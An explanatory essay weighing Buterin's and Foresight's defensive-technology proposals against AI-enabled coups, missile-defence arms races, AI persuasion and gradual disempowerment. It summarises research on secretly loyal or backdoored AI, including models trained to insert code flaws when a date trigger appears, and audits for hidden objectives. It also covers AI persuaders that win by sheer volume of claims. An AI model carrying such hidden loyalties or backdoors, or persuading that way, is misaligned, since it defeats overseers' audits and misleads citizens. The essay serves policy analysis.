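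Defences vary greatly in how much power they give their operators. An air filter gives its operator no power over other people. A network of anti-drone posts could fire on the residents it was built to protect, and sensors that locate an infected household could help police locate other households. A company that sends security updates to a million machines could also send them harmful software. In *My response to AI 2027*, Buterin recognised part of this problem when he worried that governments might "get lazy and all depend on Palantir", an American company that sells data software to armies and police forces, instead of using local and open-source technology.

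### Seizing power with AI

Someone who wants to seize a government illegally usually needs help from many people, who may refuse. In December 2024 President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law and sent soldiers to parliament. Many moved slowly or avoided confrontation, enough lawmakers got inside to vote against the decree, and Yoon withdrew it within hours.

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that AI could remove a check on coups by doing the work of people who might refuse to take part. Suppose a plot needs 100 officers, and each has an independent 5% chance of refusing or exposing it. The chance that nobody does is about 0.6%. If obedient AI systems replace 95 of the officers, the chance rises to 77%.

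Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe several ways a small group could use AI to seize power. A head of state could fill the army and civil service with AI systems that obey no one else. A company's leaders could train an AI to be secretly loyal to them and then sell it to the army. If that AI helped to build its successors, it could pass the loyalty on. A few people in a company or government could keep the best AI for themselves and use it to plan, hack or design weapons while everyone else had something weaker.

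Nobody has carried out such a coup, so the evidence covers only parts of one. In 2024 Anthropic's researchers trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this behaviour. The company later gave four teams a model with a hidden objective and asked them to find it. Three succeeded. The fourth, which could talk to the model but not examine its internal workings or training data, failed. A parliament or an army that buys AI from a company may well have the same limited access.

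In his essay on the 2042 story, Buterin argued that if superintelligent AI does cause a catastrophe, militaries are realistically the most likely culprits, because they are willing to do frightening things and can easily make mistakes. He pointed to the past half-century of biosecurity. The Soviet Union, for example, joined the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons and then ran a huge secret programme to make them. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 64 people.

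Buterin also expected any government that regulates AI to exempt its own military and the companies that work closely with it. The European Union's AI Act does exclude systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. In his reply to *AI 2027*, Buterin wrote that militaries would push for the same exemption from any treaty on advanced hardware. He said this "must not be allowed", because AI progress limited to armies might be more dangerous than progress open to everyone.

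The weekly permission for AI chips that Buterin suggested was partly meant to make such exemptions impossible. The three international bodies would sign a code that works for every chip or for none, so a government could not keep its army's chips running while everyone else's stopped. At least one of the three would have no military ties, and inspectors would check hardware at random. This is a good answer to favouritism, but it covers only chips that contain the mechanism. A government that makes its own chips could leave the mechanism out of those it sends to its army, and inspectors could check them only if the army let them in.

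Buterin's other reply is to spread AI widely, so that no small group has capabilities that others lack. In *Advanced AI possible futures*, the Centre for Future Generations (CFG) notes that open-weight models help prevent concentration of power but need strong defences against misuse. Defensive technology can therefore help prevent coups indirectly. If filters and verified software made it safe for many people to have powerful AI, governments would have less reason to restrict it to a few.

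A parliament with an AI as good as the president's might learn of a plot sooner, but it would still have no robot soldiers. The most important decisions are who can give the robots orders, whether the robots refuse unlawful ones, and whether one company supplies them all. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar therefore want AI systems that will not help anyone seize power, audits for secret loyalties, and several independent groups with access to the most capable systems. Better auditing tools may be the most helpful defensive technology here, but someone independent of the government and the company has to be allowed to use them.

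### How a missile shield can weaken deterrence

Countries with nuclear weapons deter one another by being able to retaliate after an attack. Suppose country B has 300 warheads, and country A builds a shield that stops 80% of the warheads fired at it. The table shows how many would hit A in different situations.

| Situation | Warheads that hit A without a shield | With the shield |
|---|---|---|
| B attacks first with all 300 | 300 | 60 |
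| B retaliates after A's first strike destroys 90% of its warheads | 30 | 6 |
| B retaliates after A also finds its submarines and destroys 99% | 3 | 0.6 |

The shield does not save A from a full attack, because 60 warheads would still destroy its main cities. The shield is far more useful if A strikes first and has to stop only the warheads B has left. B's leaders have to consider this possibility even if A's leaders never intend it. To be sure of hitting A with 30 warheads after a first strike, B would now need 150 to survive, and therefore about 1,500 in total, five times as many as before. This is the security dilemma that Jervis described.

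B could also decide to launch its missiles as soon as its sensors report an attack, before A's warheads land. That makes false alarms much more dangerous. In 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported five incoming American missiles, and Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, correctly judged that the report was wrong.

The superpowers once accepted this argument. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty that strictly limited missile defences, but the United States withdrew in 2002. In 2018 Vladimir Putin presented new weapons that he described as Russia's answer to American defences. They included a nuclear-powered cruise missile and a nuclear-powered torpedo, both designed to go around missile defences instead of through them.

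Until recently, American policy was to defend the country against a small missile attack by a state such as North Korea and to deter Russia and China. The existing system has 44 interceptors in Alaska and California and has hit its target in a little over half of its tests. In January 2025 President Trump ordered a much larger shield, later named Golden Dome, to defend against missiles from any adversary, including Russia and China, partly with interceptors in orbit. In May he said it would cost about $175 billion, be working in about three years and stop close to 100% of missiles.

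Independent estimates are much less favourable. In 2025 the Congressional Budget Office estimated that the orbiting interceptors alone would cost between $161 billion and $542 billion over 20 years, even for a system that could stop only one or two missiles from a country like North Korea. Todd Harrison of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, estimated that versions of the whole shield would cost between $252 billion and $3.6 trillion over 20 years, depending on what they were supposed to stop.

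Physics explains much of the expense. An interceptor that attacks a missile soon after launch has only a few minutes to reach it, and satellites in low orbit move constantly, so most are out of range at any moment. A 2025 study for the American Physical Society found that about 16,000 orbiting interceptors would be needed to try to stop ten modern solid-fuel missiles launched together, or 1,600 for each missile. An adversary that added ten more missiles at the same sites could force the United States to put roughly as many interceptors into orbit again. This is a clear case of offence dominance, because each extra missile costs much less than the interceptors needed to counter it.

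The shield would therefore probably fail against a large Russian attack. It could still worsen the arms race, because Russian and Chinese planners cannot be sure it will fail and have to prepare in case it works better against the missiles they have left after a first strike.

Tracking submarines helps a navy protect itself, but it can also threaten a rival's nuclear deterrent, because submarines are the weapons most likely to survive a first strike. Britain has four that carry nuclear missiles and usually keeps only one on patrol. If an enemy could follow that one continuously, it could threaten the whole British deterrent. AI could make this easier by combining faint signals from sonar, satellites and underwater drones. No public evidence shows that any country can reliably track all of a rival's submarines, and quieter boats and decoys may keep submarines hidden even as tracking improves.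 Still, OpenAI reports, based on research and discussions with national security officials, that AI is becoming capable enough to begin disrupting the foundations of international stability.

Supporters of missile defence have a good argument that a modest shield could save millions of lives if a single missile were launched by mistake or North Korea fired a handful. Such a shield would hardly affect a country with hundreds of warheads. But neither side can easily prove that a modest shield won't be expanded.

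Sharing the technology might help, since two equally good shields would be less threatening than one. President Reagan offered to share his planned missile shield with the Soviet Union in the 1980s, but Mikhail Gorbachev did not believe him. Even an honest offer would leave a dangerous period when only one side had a working shield. Two good shields could still favour whoever struck first.

Buterin's proposals for local food and power production avoid most of this problem, because they stop no warheads and so do little to weaken a rival's ability to retaliate. Some Cold War strategists worried, though, that large shelter programmes would look like preparation for war. A village with solar panels is much less likely to cause alarm, because people also have ordinary reasons to install them.

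### Persuasion

Defences against persuasion matter because a population that trusts the wrong AI may switch off every other defence. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments, with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations, that tested whether AI could out-argue skilled people.

In the main experiments, each participant rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a person or an AI arguing for it, typically for 14 minutes, and then rated it again. Hackenburg and colleagues compared the results with those of people who had chatted with an AI about something neutral. On average, ordinary people moved opinions by 4.7 points, winners of a persuasion tournament by 7.2, and professional canvassers, who had typically had about 10,000 conversations in their careers, by 6.9.

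The strongest human opponents were 56 competitive debaters, including four world champions. They chose the topics, prepared in advance and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Most of them later returned for eight hours of training with the AI that had beaten them. In this training, they could see what the AI would have written at any point in their past conversations.

| Persuader | Average words per message | Average time to reply | Average shift in opinion, in points |
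|---|---|---|---|
| Debaters | 54 | 95 seconds | 8.3 |
| Debaters after training | 59 | 110 seconds | 9.7 |
| AI held to human length and speed | 55 | 92 seconds | about 9.7 |
| AI without those limits | 294 | under 1 second | 13.9 |

The AI's advantage over the trained debaters disappeared when the researchers slowed it down, which cut its checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Across all the human and AI groups, the number of claims closely predicted how far opinions moved, and the number of accurate claims predicted it less well. Whether participants thought a persuader had lied had almost no relation to the share of the persuader's claims that were false.

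The effect extended to donations. In the last experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children, whose fundraising the canvassing firm had run for seven years. The canvassers raised the average gift by about 7 pence and the AI by about 21 pence.

Five to ten months later, the AI's effect on participants' opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was too small to detect. If a campaign's AI talked to a fifth of the electorate, average opinion would shift by about 2.6 points immediately but by only about 0.4 points five to ten months later. Timing and repetition would therefore matter a great deal, and a campaign would struggle to get that many people to chat for 14 minutes. The participants had volunteered for paid surveys, so other people might respond differently.

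Buterin proposed two defences in his reply to *AI 2027*. People would get information from many separate places, so that nobody could control all of it, and each person would have an AI that runs on their own device and is explicitly loyal to them. A person facing a superintelligent persuader would then have help from a slightly less intelligent analyst.

The experiments give some support to this idea, because an assistant could check claims that people cannot judge for themselves. But the assistant would also have to supply the arguments that the persuader left out. If a fifth of the AI's 37 claims were false and the assistant removed them all, about 30 true claims would remain, chosen by the persuader to support one side. That is still more than twice as many as the slowed-down AI made.

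The assistant could also slow the conversation down by letting through only a short message every minute or two. Like crude defences that work against unknown germs, this doesn't require the assistant to understand the argument or be as clever as the persuader. It would have brought the AI in these experiments down to the level of a trained debater, which is still a strong persuader, and the AI can hold millions of conversations at once. Nobody in the study had an assistant, so its value is untested. The researchers could test it by repeating the experiment and giving assistants to half of the participants.

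Defences against AI persuasion need wide coverage, because a voter whose assistant filters every message still has to live under the government that other voters elect. Buterin admitted that getting everyone to use such tools would be very difficult, especially in the few years that *AI 2027* allows. He thought it might be enough to equip the people who make important decisions, such as politicians, civil servants and programmers, many of whom already consult several AI systems. That might protect a government from a deceptive AI, but most voters would still be exposed to AI persuasion during elections.

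An assistant can also mislead its owner. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that even if everyone had equal access to persuasive AI, power could flow to the companies that supply it, because they decide which positions their models will argue for. Companies also decide this for models that argue back. Running the assistant on the owner's device stops a company from reading the owner's messages or changing the assistant remotely, but does not remove a bias the company trained into it. Buterin's answer would be many open models from different developers, which would help if they did not all share the same bias.

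Cheap, skilled advocacy could also help a small charity compete with a rich opponent, and people who hear more factual claims may end up better informed if the claims are true. Hackenburg and colleagues think this depends on whether AI is more accurate than the political advertising it replaces. In their study, some models were more accurate than the human persuaders and others were much less accurate.

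### Losing influence without an attack

All the dangers so far involve someone who attacks, deceives or seizes control. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose influence without anyone doing so. It argues that governments, markets and cultures serve people fairly well mainly because they depend on people. The power people have through voting, striking and choosing what to buy rests partly on the fact that an economy could not function without workers, or a state without taxpayers and soldiers. If AI systems do that work better and more cheaply, this dependence ends and people's power weakens.

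For more than a century, workers have received about 60% of the income the American economy produces, and household spending accounts for about 70% of it. Businesses mostly make what people want because people have money, and people have money mostly because they work. If an economy produces 100 units and pays 60 in wages, and AI then triples output to 300 while the share paid in wages falls to 10%, the economy will look very successful, but total wages will have halved to 30.

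A government could easily afford to make up the loss by transferring another 30 units to households, a tenth of everything produced. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that it would keep paying, because a state funded by taxes on AI companies no longer depends on its citizens' work and has less reason to represent them. Many political scientists see a similar pattern in states funded by oil, which tend to tax their people lightly and give them little say. Norway is an exception, but it was a stable democracy before it found oil.

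Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In the milder one, people still live comfortably on investments or public payments but lose control over what the economy does, until most of its activity serves AI systems. In the worse one, AI companies outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, and even necessities become too expensive. Each change could make the next one harder to resist. For example, companies that profit from replacing people could spend their profits on lobbying and advertising, which would weaken political opposition to replacing more of them.

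A firm that keeps people in charge of its decisions loses customers to a faster one that does not. Air filters, proofs and missile shields cannot prevent this, because every step is legal and chosen by someone. Hackenburg and colleagues' experiment suggests a small example. An AI held to human speed was no more persuasive than a trained debater, so a campaign that slowed its AI down on principle would lose its advantage to one that did not.

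*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they all assume uninterrupted progress in AI. The argument loses most of its force if progress stalls while people still do much of the work. It is also weaker if voters use their current power to establish rights to income and a share in ownership before they need them. Kulveit and colleagues would reply that the people who benefit from change would oppose such laws. They write that "no one has a concrete plausible plan" for stopping the process, and that making each AI system obey its designers would not be enough. They recommend measuring how much influence people are losing and finding ways to protect it.

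Buterin addresses this problem mostly outside his work on defence. Once developers have built AI as tools, he wants them to connect people to it more and more closely, through virtual reality, sensors that read muscle signals and eventually devices linked to the brain. He hopes superintelligence will eventually be a combination of machines and people. People's influence would then depend on the human part adding something, because a combination that worked faster without its human would face the same pressure as the firm.

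His proposal for funding public projects, deep funding, is more immediately practical. Human jurors compare a small random sample of projects, and anyone can enter an AI model that fills in the remaining comparisons. The system then combines the models to best match the jurors' answers. People therefore decide what counts as valuable, while AI makes most of the comparisons. The method could be used for many other decisions, but only where whoever controls the money wants people to decide.

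The local ownership in Foresight's d/acc scenario could protect some people from the worse outcome. A household that owns solar panels and a share of a community battery has an income that does not depend on wages, and it gains when AI companies push up the price of electricity, while a tenant with neither only pays more. However, a neighbourhood with its own electricity supply would still have little influence over an economy run by AI.

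Nora Ammann of ARIA, the British research agency, is one of Kulveit's co-authors. In the Future of Life Institute podcast interview *How to avoid two AI catastrophes*, she discusses secure software and computer systems that favour defence, along with AI-supported bargaining and public goods that promote stability. Her work suggests that supporters of defence can take gradual loss of influence seriously, as long as they treat it as a separate problem.

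### Which threats each text answers

The table compares Buterin's 2042 story, Foresight's d/acc scenario and Buterin's reply to *AI 2027*. "Answered" means the writer describes a defence that would be enough if it worked as described, and "partly answered" means it would deal with only some of the threat. Neither mark means the defence would work in practice. The Foresight column draws on Foresight Institute's announcement, the summary on its website and its description of local power and food, so other parts of the scenario may answer threats marked "not addressed".

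| Threat | Buterin's 2042 story | Foresight's d/acc scenario | Buterin's reply to *AI 2027* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineered pandemics | Partly answered: filters, testers and masks end an outbreak, but nobody designed the virus | Not addressed: the summary names no defence against disease | Partly answered: cleaner air, tests and immunity, but a biological war stays very dangerous |
| Cyberattack | Partly answered: cryptography protects health data, but nobody attacks the devices | Partly answered: local power keeps running if the main grid fails | Answered: developers find flaws before release |
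| Mirror bacteria | Not addressed: the only threat is a virus | Partly answered: container farms could supply some food if crops failed | Not addressed: named, then set aside |
| Armed drones | Not addressed: the story has no weapons | Partly answered: local power survives strikes on the main grid | Partly answered: relies on local anti-drone defence but does not describe it |
| Nuclear war | Not addressed: the story has no war | Partly answered: local food and power would help survivors | Not addressed: concentrates on germs, hacking and persuasion |
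| Seizure of power | Partly answered: private data and personal AI leave less to seize | Partly answered: communities share control | Partly answered: local control of security and no military exemption |
| Misaligned AI | Not addressed: the AI assistants are loyal | Not addressed: controllable AI belongs to the separate Tool AI scenario | Partly answered: defences may deter an attack if the AI does not control them |
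| Persuasion | Partly answered: prediction markets help people judge alarming news | Not addressed: the summary names no defence against persuasion | Partly answered: personal AI helps its owner, but universal use is unlikely |
| Gradual loss of influence | Not addressed: people still make the decisions | Partly answered: local ownership and cooperation | Not addressed: the danger is an AI that attacks |
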